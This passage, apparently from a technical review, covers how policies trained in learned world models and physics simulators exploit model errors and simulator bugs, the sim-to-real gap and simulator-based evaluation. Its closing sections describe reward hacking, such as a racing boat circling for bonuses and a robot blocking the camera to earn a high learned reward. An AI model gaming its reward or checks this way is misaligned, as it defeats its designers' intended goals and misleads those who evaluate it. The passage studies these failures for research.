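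In many of these experiments, researchers train a policy on rollouts from the world model, and the policy then acts without using the model to plan each step. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that prediction errors then shape the policy itself instead of affecting one decision at a time. In most of the experiments, the "true" environment is a video game or a physics simulator, so the true score is easy to measure.

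### A learned game without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber reported the best-known case in 2018. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned version of the game.

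In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller extinguished it by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller reached states unlike those in the training data, where the model was wrong. They add that the controller received the prediction network's internal state as an input, so it could learn movements that manipulated that state directly.

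The prediction network gives probabilities for the next frame, and the learned game draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draws are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 real games each:

| Temperature | Score inside the model | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | +1,864 |
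| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores 210, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any policy would have scored close to the maximum there, so training had no useful signal. The huge gap at that temperature therefore came from the model being wrong for every policy, rather than from a clever search.

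At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one. The controller scored higher in the real game than in training, and it beat the public leaderboard's previous best score of 820. More randomness makes it harder for the controller to rely on any particular faulty prediction, but at 1.30 the learned game was so erratic that the controller learned less. An engineer who relied on scores inside the model would have chosen 0.10, the worst setting, so choosing well required tests in the real game. The table compares only finished controllers, so it doesn't show how the gap developed during training.

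### Short rollouts from real states

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, "model exploitation" became a set phrase after Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and one from the following year. The later paper, *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), proposed keeping rollouts short. The agent acts in the true environment and stores the states it visits. It then picks stored states at random, runs the model for *k* steps from each, and trains its policy on the results. Every rollout therefore starts from a real state, and errors have only *k* steps to build up.

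Their theory shows when this is worthwhile. Let *p* measure how far the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and let *m* be the share of probability that the model misplaces in one step under the new policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon of *h*, their bound simplifies to

true value ≥ value from short rollouts − 2*h*(*h*γᵏ*p* + *km*).

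Longer rollouts shrink the term with *p*, which reflects data from an outdated policy, and increase the term with *m*, which reflects model error. Lengthening the rollouts from *k* to *k* + 1 steps changes the bracket by *m* − γᵏ*p*, so an extra step helps only while γᵏ*p* is larger than *m*. If γ is 0.99 and *p* is 0.05, the best length is 92 steps for *m* = 0.02 and 23 steps for *m* = 0.04. For *m* = 0.06 it is zero, which means not using the model.

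Janner and colleagues first derived their bound by assuming that a policy change of size *p* adds 2*p* to the model's error. Under that assumption, the error always exceeds *p*, so the best rollout length is always zero. They then measured the error and found that policy changes affected it less when the model had trained on more data, which justified some use of the model.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method worked best when the rollouts grew from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, even though the model was still fairly accurate over that length. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a standard method without a model achieved in 3 million.

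Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation and found little. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the true simulator. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the true returns. Selecting policies by their returns in the model inflates those returns, so some other error must have lowered them by more.

### Missed grasps that seem to succeed

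Three robot studies from 2026 examine models that predict success where the robot fails. One of them, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), trains a network to improve plans. The network starts from an all-zero plan and revises it eight times. Before each revision, a world model predicts the plan's outcome, and another network estimates how many steps that outcome is from the goal. The world model stays fixed during training, so training reinforces any revision that lowers this estimate, even if the world model's prediction is wrong.

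One task was to move a cube to a marked position with a simulated robot arm. Sommer and Schilling examined the failed attempts and found that one of their two world models, LeWorldModel, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. Better search can't fix this, because a plan that misses the cube can score as well as one that grasps it.

They therefore corrected the model. They ran the trained planner in the simulator and recorded 3,600 attempts. They mixed these in equal parts with the original expert data, retrained the world model on the mixture, and then retrained the planner. They did this twice for each world model and kept the round that performed better on separate validation tasks.

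An arm that doesn't move succeeds on 56% of the tasks. Sommer and Schilling therefore also give an adjusted score, (*s* − 56)/(100 − 56), where *s* is the planner's success rate in per cent. This score is the fraction of the possible improvement over not moving that the planner achieves.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
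| LeWorldModel (one round) | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM (two rounds) | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

With LeWorldModel, the planner solved three or four more of the 150 test tasks. With PLDM, failures fell by more than half, but a single round may have made little difference. On the validation tasks, the PLDM planner succeeded 83% of the time after one round and 90% after two.

False attachments became much rarer in LeWorldModel after retraining, which supports the view that they had caused some of the failures. But retraining also used more data of every kind, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from training on the failures in particular.

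### How a false success misleads training

The other two studies, *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), concern *vision-language-action models*, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In their main ablation tests, both studies started from a policy that had learned from one demonstration per task. A video world model then generated what the camera would see as the policy acted, and another network judged from the generated frames whether the task had succeeded.

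Both teams used a training method that compares a group of attempts with each other. If an attempt earns reward *R*, training makes its actions more likely in proportion to

*A* = (*R* − group average) / group standard deviation,

and less likely if *A* is negative. The formula treats a false success exactly like a real one. Suppose a group has eight attempts and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If four attempts succeed, *A* is 0.94 for each of them. If only one succeeds, its *A* is 2.47. A false success therefore has the most influence on tasks that the policy can't yet do, where it may be the only apparent success in the group.

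The policy then repeats the actions that produced the false success, and the world model rewards them again. As the policy changes, it also moves away from the model's training data, so more of the model's predictions may be wrong.

### Retraining on the new policy's attempts

Jiang and colleagues made three changes. They stabilized the video model, partly by showing it the first frame of the attempt at every step. They started some rollouts from recorded states shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, so that fewer errors build up before that point. Halfway through, they recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and retrained the world model on them.

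They tested the last two changes separately on two sets of ten simulated tasks, called Spatial and Object:

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Full method, but all rollouts start at the beginning | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
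| Full method (1,500 attempts by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one) | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

Unlike the cube study, this experiment controlled for the amount of added data. Another 1,000 attempts by the original policy raised the average by 1.7 points, while 1,000 by the improved policy raised it by 6.7, so the source of the data mattered more than the amount.

Jiang and colleagues also tracked both scores during training, which gives the most direct evidence of exploitation among the three robot studies. Before they retrained the world model, success inside it could keep rising while true success lagged behind. After retraining, the two scores agreed more closely. Even the policy trained with the uncorrected model did far better than the original policy, so the errors limited the benefit of training but didn't eliminate it.

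The full method also helped on physical robots. Average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise arm, with 30 trials per task. These tests compare the full method with the original policy, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

### Smaller rewards for doubtful video

Chen and colleagues left the world model as it was and changed the reward. They trained a network to estimate how unreliable each generated clip of eight frames is, on a scale *H* from 0 to 1. Its training examples were generated clips paired with recordings of what really happened, which the team compared for appearance, depth and motion, along with a separate score for image quality. During policy training, the reward becomes

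(1 − α*H*) · *R*,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. In a check against human judgements of 50 clips, the network gave a faulty clip a higher score than a sound one 94% of the time. A measure of image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the better-looking clips were more often the faulty ones.

These are the true success rates with α = 0.3, at three points in training:

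| Tasks | Training steps | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80 | 61.6% | 73.2% |
| Spatial | 120 | 64.6% | 74.4% |
| Spatial | 200 | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 80 | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Object | 120 | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Object | 200 | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 80 | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Goal | 120 | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| Goal | 200 | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The penalty clearly helped on one set of tasks, helped slightly on another by the end of training, and did some harm on the third. With α = 1, success on the Goal tasks reached 66.2%, but choosing α by its results on the same tasks overstates the method's benefit. Without the penalty, true success on the Object tasks fell between steps 120 and 200, as it would if the agent exploited the model more with longer training. But it kept rising on the other two sets, so the fall may be due to chance.

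Because training compares rewards within each group, the penalty has no effect when only one attempt in a group appears to succeed. In a group of eight, reducing that attempt's reward from 1 to 0.7 also reduces the group's average and standard deviation by 30%, so *A* is still 2.47. If two of the eight attempts appear to succeed, one with *H* = 0 and the other with *H* = 1, setting α = 0.3 changes their values of *A* from 1.62 each to 1.96 and 1.21. Training still encourages the doubtful attempt, but less than the sound one.

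Chen and colleagues also compared their method with a version of WoVR that never retrains the world model, so the results don't show how their method compares with full WoVR. On a physical robot, their policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for the WoVR version and 27 for the original policy. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Molecules that one model overrates

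Chemists who search for drugs by computer often score candidate molecules with a learned model instead of a laboratory test. Although this surrogate is not a world model, a search can exploit its errors in the same way.

Philipp Renz and colleagues showed in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019) that algorithms searching for molecules can exploit errors in the model that scores the molecules. They split data on known molecules in half and trained a model on one half to predict whether a molecule acts on a particular protein. They also trained two control models, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. They then ran algorithms that searched for molecules the original model scored highly. The original model's scores rose more than the control models' scores, so part of the apparent improvement came from peculiarities of the original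 model and its training data.

The control scorers are models too, so a low control score doesn't prove that a molecule would fail in the laboratory. In 2022, Maxime Langevin and colleagues traced the gap to the scorers rather than the search algorithms, and found that using more suitable scorers could prevent it. The two findings are compatible, because the optimizer's curse affects any search guided by unreliable scores and weakens as the scores become more reliable.

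### Agents that did well inside models

Researchers who propose a remedy for exploitation have a reason to look for cases of it, so these studies can't show how common it is. Many agents have done well with learned models. Zidan and colleagues describe the Dreamer series, whose agents learn complex behaviour from rollouts inside a model, and MuZero, which reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules. MuZero's model is lossy by design, because it predicts only the quantities that matter for planning.

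Frequently updating the world model with new experience is one likely reason for such successes. DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer for physical robots, keeps collecting experience with its latest policy and uses it to update the world model. According to *Physical AI*, this lets the system learn from errors that the policy encounters in use. Short planning horizons probably help too. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed little on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. The paper attributes this to the agent planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

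Training a policy inside a world model can make better use of real data than training on the data directly. Jiang and colleagues gave each method 2,500 real attempts per set of tasks. Applying the same kind of training directly to these attempts raised average success across four sets of tasks from 40.5% to 44.6%. Using the attempts to train a world model, then training the policy inside it with the full method, raised average success to 69.5%.

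### Which errors someone could have named beforehand

In most of the harmful errors in the robot studies, the model showed success where the robot failed, as one would expect from selection. The kind of error was often predictable too. At low temperatures, Ha and Schmidhuber's model almost always picks the most likely next frame. If monsters usually don't fire at a given moment, a game generated this way will contain too few fireballs. Watching a few rollouts with random actions would have confirmed this before anyone trained a controller.

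The false grasps were also predictable if the expert data contained few misses, since Xu and colleagues found the same bias in a video model trained only on successful demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues did identify where errors would matter. For each task, they chose in advance the point where the original policy usually approaches failure, and started rollouts from there.

The particular behaviour that exploits an error is much harder to foresee. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell a case from 2020 in which agents played hide-and-seek in a hand-written physics simulator. The seekers learned to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. Anyone could have found that rule in the code, but the designers did not anticipate box-riding.

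*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting world models with human judgements about which of two rollouts looks more realistic, because recognizing an error is easier than predicting it. In its experiments on small games, a program that knew the true rules made these judgements, so the results don't test how well people would do. They do suggest that the likely places for errors can be identified beforehand. When the rollouts started where several models disagreed, 1,600 judgements raised the share of correct predictions in one set of mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting points were chosen at random.

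Correcting a model's known errors doesn't show which errors an agent will exploit next. Sommer and Schilling say that characterizing when exploitation returns after retraining is an open problem. With a corrected model, the agent chooses different plans, and those plans may depend on errors that none of the recorded failures revealed.

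## The gap between simulators and the physical world

Most robot simulators are world models that engineers write by hand. They use equations for mass, force and friction to calculate how a pushed cup moves, instead of learning it from recorded pushes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of robot hands, 54 of which describe training a policy by trial and error in such a simulator.

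The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and its performance in the physical world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this gap from the physical inaccuracies that cause it. A policy trained in a simulator with many inaccuracies can still work in the physical world if it tolerates them.

### What the equations leave out

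Aljalbout and colleagues list the usual simplifications in simulators. Most simulators treat objects and robot arms as perfectly rigid, although real arms bend and vibrate. Simulators rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a real motor may deliver less force than the simulated one. They also tend to omit wear and temperature changes.

Simulated sensors and motors are often free of error too. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, studied a navigation simulator that by default gave the agent its exact position and carried out every movement exactly. On their real robot, position estimates from the wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40 cm, and even those from a laser scanner were off by about 7 cm. Leaving out delays also causes position errors. If a simulator omits a real robot's 50-millisecond delay between camera and motor, a gripper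 moving at half a metre per second will be 2.5 cm past the position on which the policy based its command when the motor responds.

Contact is harder to simulate. Let *d* be the distance between two rigid bodies and *F* the force pushing them apart. Then

*d* ≥ 0, *F* ≥ 0, *d* · *F* = 0.

In an idealized model of contact, bodies can't overlap or pull on each other, and they push only when they touch. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, 2026) explains how such conditions, together with a friction law, determine whether surfaces separate, stick or slide. Solving these conditions exactly is slow and sometimes impossible, so simulators use approximations.

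Engineers can often work out a simulator's error from the approximation that causes it. For example, if a simulator treats contact as a stiff spring, objects sink into each other by a depth equal to the load divided by the stiffness. A cup weighing 3 newtons sinks 1 mm into a table with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre, and a cup twice as heavy sinks 2 mm.

Another common approximation makes friction increase with sliding speed until it reaches full strength at, say, 1 mm per second. A cup on a slope of 0.2 with a friction coefficient of 0.4 should stay put. In the simulator it has to slide at 0.5 mm per second to get enough friction, so it creeps downhill by 3 cm a minute.

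Beker describes creep and lift-off as artifacts of simplifying the contact problem to make it easier to solve. In a common simplification, a sliding object hovers at a height of about friction coefficient × speed × time step, which is 0.4 mm for a coefficient of 0.4, a speed of 1 metre per second and a time step of 1 millisecond.

*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) sets out the physical approximations in each of the main simulators. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes three of these simulators. Drake uses springs and smoothed friction, MuJoCo's approximation produces unphysical effects when objects slip, and Bullet may stop calculating before it reaches a solution.

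Nobody can list a learned model's approximations by reading its weights. Sommer and Schilling, for example, had to examine failed attempts to discover their model's false grasps. But a simulator's list of approximations covers only the simplifications its engineers know about. The standard friction law has no term for the direction of sliding, and people used it for a long time before Ma and Rodriguez measured how much that direction mattered on plywood. The list also leaves out programming errors.

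### Controllers that used simulator bugs

Artificial evolution is a search that repeatedly copies the best-scoring designs with small random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which this search found bugs the programmers had missed. In one case from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, and some swam at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

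The cause was the Euler method, a simple way to advance a simulation by one time step Δ*t*. For a limb that swings back and forth like a spring with frequency ω, it computes

new position = *x* + *v*Δ*t*, new velocity = *v* − ω²*x*Δ*t*.

The limb's energy is proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*² and should stay constant. Substituting the new values shows that each step instead multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔ*t*)². Over 100 steps, the energy grows by 1% when ωΔ*t* is 0.01 and nearly triples when ωΔ*t* is 0.1. A physicist could have predicted that the simulator would add energy to fast movements, but probably not that a creature would learn to swim by twitching as a result.

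Sims's creatures also exploited a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked two corners of their bodies together in a certain way. In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, simulated soft robots exploited a rule that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. They shrank to a few cells, so their lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, which made the robots drift across the floor.

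Kadian and colleagues found a mismatch between simulation and reality that had affected research results. In their simulator, Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. Agents trained in Habitat learned to cut corners by sliding around obstacles. The researchers scanned a laboratory to build a matching simulation and tested nine navigation models in both. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. On a measure that also rewards short paths, the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

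Changing a few settings raised the correlation to 0.844 and reduced the reversals to 5. Because the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest correlation, 0.844 is probably somewhat too high.

### An early test of noise

One of the first careful measurements of the gap came from Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, and evolved small neural networks to steer it. One task was to avoid obstacles and the other was to approach a lamp. For each task, they evolved five controllers with no noise in the simulated sensors and motors, five with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and five with twice that amount. They then ran the controllers on the robot and rated how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10:

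| Noise in the simulator | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The ratings are subjective and each average covers only five controllers, but the realistic amount of noise ranked first on both tasks. The direction of the mismatch was also mostly predictable. Controllers from the noiseless simulator generally behaved more erratically on the robot than in simulation, while those from the noisiest simulator mostly behaved less erratically.

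Individual failures were more surprising. One controller from the noiseless simulator circled the simulated room indefinitely by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, and because the controller ignored the sensors on one side, the robot hit things. Another controller depended on more noise than the real sensors produced. It drove forwards only when random fluctuations pushed the readings on both sides above a threshold. On the real robot, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

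### Measuring the real system

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system and set the simulator's constants to match. Jakobi and colleagues wrote equations for the Khepera robot's sensors and wheels, then chose values for the undetermined constants that fitted recorded readings. If the only fault is a wrong friction coefficient, one careful sliding experiment is enough to correct it.

Fitting a simulator's constants to measurements removes errors caused by wrong constants, for as long as the constants stay the same. It can't add a missing mechanism, and may hide one. Suppose a simulator models a cup sliding across a level table, but the real table tilts by about 6 degrees. If the friction coefficient is 0.3, the cup will slide as if it were 0.2 downhill and 0.4 uphill. An engineer who measures only downhill pushes will set the coefficient to 0.2, and the simulator will then match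 every downhill test. But when it predicts that an uphill push will move the cup 50 cm, the cup will move only 25 cm.

### Varying the parameters at random

*Domain randomization* avoids relying on a single set of constants. At the start of each training attempt, the simulator draws its parameters θ, such as friction and mass, at random from chosen ranges. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average score,

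E[*J*(π, θ)],

where *J*(π, θ) is the policy's score under parameters θ. Josh Tobin and colleagues made the method widely known in 2017 by applying it to images. They trained a network to locate objects using simulated pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions, so that a real picture would look like one more variation.

Randomization prevents the policy from relying on one exact value, such as a turn of precisely 90 degrees. This reduces the harm from poorly measured constants, although it doesn't make the simulator more accurate.

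A policy that can't identify the parameters of its environment has to compromise between their possible values. Suppose it must slide a cup 50 cm, and the simulated friction coefficient is equally often 0.2 or 0.4. The distance is *c*/μ, where *c* depends on the release speed. The average squared error is lowest when *c* is 12 cm, which sends the cup 60 cm on the slippery table and 30 cm on the rough one. On a real table with a coefficient of 0.3, in the middle of the range, the cup travels 40 cm and stops 10 cm short. A policy given the coefficient would have reached the target.

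A policy with a memory can do better by making a test push and estimating the friction. But it can only account for the cup's motion using parameters that varied in training. On the tilted table, a long downhill slide would lead it to estimate low friction and then push too gently uphill, so the cup would again stop at 25 cm. Widening the range of friction doesn't help, because both 0.2 and 0.4 were already inside it. The engineer would have to anticipate the tilt and vary it in training.

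Jakobi and colleagues had hoped that extra noise would similarly blur a simulator's faults, but their results gave only inconclusive support. The controller that needed noisy sensors also shows that when there is too much variation, a policy can come to rely on it.

### Learning a correction from real data

A third remedy keeps the simulator and trains a model on its errors:

next state = simulator's prediction + *r*(state, action),

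where *r* learns the average difference between real and simulated outcomes. This can correct a missing mechanism without anyone identifying it. If the data include pushes in both directions on the tilted table, *r* can learn that the cup goes too far one way and not far enough the other. However, *r* is itself a learned model, so it is reliable only within the range of the real data.

Researchers who only want to know how well a policy works can correct its score instead. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a smaller number of pairs, in which a real and a simulated trial start from the same conditions. In its simplest form, the estimate is

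average of all simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

This removes the simulator's average bias on that task, whatever its cause, but the second term adds random error. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time both in simulation and in reality. With 100 real trials alone, the typical error of the estimate is 5 percentage points. With 100 pairs of real and simulated trials and practically unlimited further simulation, the error falls to 3.2 points if the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, but rises to 5.9 points if the correlation is 0.3. The correction reduces the error only when the correlation is above 0.5.

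According to the paper, the spread of these differences varies with the task, the policy and the kind of change in conditions. To raise the correlation between simulated and real results, its experiments averaged over 20 simulated trials for each real one, with starting positions drawn from a 2 cm square around the real starting position.

### How well physics simulators rank policies

Developers often use a simulator to choose between policies, and for that purpose the ranking matters more than the exact success rates. Recent studies therefore report three measures. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, and *Spearman correlation* compares only the rankings. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how large the ranking mistakes are in terms of real success rates. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator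 ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest real difference in success rate. It then averages these differences across all policies.

Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time in the physical world, and a simulator predicts 30%, 35% and 10%. The simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.10, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.067. The Pearson correlation is 0.91 even though every prediction is 10 to 30 percentage points too low, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a large bias.

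*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The tests changed the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object. These are the averages over the kinds of change that each simulator supports:

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV | Lowest and highest Spearman |
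|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 | 0.0 (vision), 1.0 (language) |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.2 (language), 0.7 (vision) |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 | 0.6 (vision and language), 0.9 (layout) |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed but no better than chance when the image changed, while SIMPLER ranked them better when the image changed than when the wording did. These results are uncertain because they cover only five policies, and a random ranking of five would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

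Briefly training the policies on demonstrations from REALM raised the simulator's average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse than before at showing which changes harm a policy most, perhaps because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks.

How well a simulator predicts real results can depend heavily on how closely it matches the real set-up. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation between simulated and real results of −0.475 for a standard benchmark and 0.895 for simulations that copied the real conditions. *WorldComposer* (2026), which builds simulations from real scenes, reports a correlation of 0.91 on three tasks, with simulated success rates close to the real ones.

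### Policies tested inside video models

Developers have also begun to test policies inside learned video models, where the policy reacts to generated images instead of real ones. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) did this with a version of the Veo 2 video model further trained on robot data. They compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks and checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials.

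The simulator ranked the policies accurately in familiar scenes, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The team then changed the background, added distracting objects or asked for an unfamiliar object. For the best policy, predicted and real success across these conditions had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06, though the predictions were again too low. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people judged the videos. Contact with small objects remained difficult to simulate, and in one video a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

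The simulator also revealed specific dangers. In one generated scene, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, and in another it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and observed the same behaviour.

Later papers report even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reached a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached 0.983 for six policies. The second test was easier because the model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so errors in the generated video couldn't change the policy's actions.

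The correlation between simulated and real success rates also depends on how much the policies differ. If a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the real success rates have a standard deviation of 20, the expected correlation is about 0.97. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the expected correlation for the same simulator falls to about 0.51. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a policy is in the second situation.

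Unlike the Veo-based simulator, many video models predict too much success. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, found that the models they used for comparison often did so. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the line that best fitted the baseline models' predictions was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087,

with a physics simulator supplying the "true" rates. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 91%. The bias is therefore largest for the policies that fail most. It mostly came from failed grasps that the models showed as successes, the same error that misleads policies trained inside such models. *DreamTrue*'s own model, with extra training to follow the robot's actions, had almost no average bias. *ProWorld* (2026) also reduced false successes, by training on simulated failures.

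This optimism varies widely between models. *MiraBench* (2026) tested three models on tasks altered so that every attempt should fail. One model showed false success in 60% of its videos, another in 38% and the third in none, with about 30 videos per model.

Even when a world model gets a policy's success rate right, it may get the kinds of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a physics simulator and a real humanoid robot. In one of the simulated test suites, the models' estimates of how often policies choose the wrong goal or carry out a step badly were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The researchers also picked small changes in a scene that sharply lowered a policy's success in the physics simulator. In 95.2% of these comparisons, the world models understated the drop in success. A developer who relied on them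 would tend to overestimate a policy's robustness.

### Why the direction depends on the task

The same physical error can make a simulator overrate a policy on one task and underrate it on another. If the simulated friction is too low, for example, a robot will push a heavy box across the floor more easily than it would in reality, but it will have more trouble holding a cup between two fingers. Engineers can therefore often predict how an error will change a movement, but they usually have to measure how it affects success.

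For policies trained outside the simulator, the gap seems to be a fairly stable bias more often than an unpredictable error, though the bias differs between simulators and tasks. The Veo-based simulator underestimated how well policies would perform in both familiar and altered scenes, but it still ranked them well.

That stability may not last once a policy has learned from the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an artifact. The Gemini policies had learned from demonstrations on real robots, so they had no chance to learn Veo's faults. Habitat's agents had trained in simulation, where sliding along walls helped them, and the simulator's competition settings predicted their real-world success poorly.

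## How a wrong model compares with a wrong objective

A robot arm that leaves a cup in the wrong place may have predicted the cup's motion badly, or its designers may have rewarded the wrong result. An onlooker can't tell which, but the two faults need different repairs. More data about sliding cups could improve the arm's predictions, while a bad reward would have to be corrected by the designers.

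Engineers can tell the two faults apart by recording what really happened. The model is wrong if its predicted states differ from the real ones, and the objective is wrong if the stated reward for the real states differs from the engineers' own judgement of the result. In Sommer and Schilling's false grasps, the model was wrong, since the cube attached to the arm only in LeWorldModel's predictions. The stated goal was sound, because leaving the cube behind counts as a failure.

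A wrong objective can lead to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated reward while doing worse by the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The circling earned points, so the boat's controller could have predicted everything correctly and still done the wrong thing.

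A learned reward model is harder to classify. This network predicts how people would rate an outcome, and engineers train an agent to earn high predicted ratings. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that earned a mistakenly high predicted rating by moving between the camera and the object it had to grasp. For the robot, the error is a wrong objective, since the real camera image did earn a high reward. For the engineers who trained the reward model, it is a wrong prediction, which they could correct by collecting human ratings of similar images.

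*WoVR* and *HaWMPO* use both kinds of network in their video-based training, with one generating the frames and another judging whether they show success. A person can tell which network caused a false success by looking at the frames. The video model was wrong if they show a grasp that never happened, and the judge was wrong if they correctly show a miss.

Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction between flawed rewards and flawed learning environments, but call the boundary fuzzy because the two together define the task. In their hide-and-seek example, riding on boxes exploits a wrong model if the simulator stands in for the physical world. If the game is the only world that matters, its physics can't be wrong, and the designers only failed to forbid the trick.

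*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also points out that limits on network size, data and computing time almost always prevent a trained system from fully achieving even a perfectly specified objective. It argues that this shortfall and a misspecified objective can each cause serious failures under strong optimization. The paper supports this claim with an argument rather than an experiment, and the harm from selecting on a faulty score depends on how the score's errors are distributed.

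### Rewards that reverse a ranking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) > *J*₁(π′), but *J*₂(π′) > *J*₂(π),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the policies' values under the two rewards in the same environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* modelled its definition of exploitation on this one, keeping the reward fixed and varying the model instead.

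One example is a robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true reward, but the designers may state a simpler one:

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Stated reward | Reversed pair |
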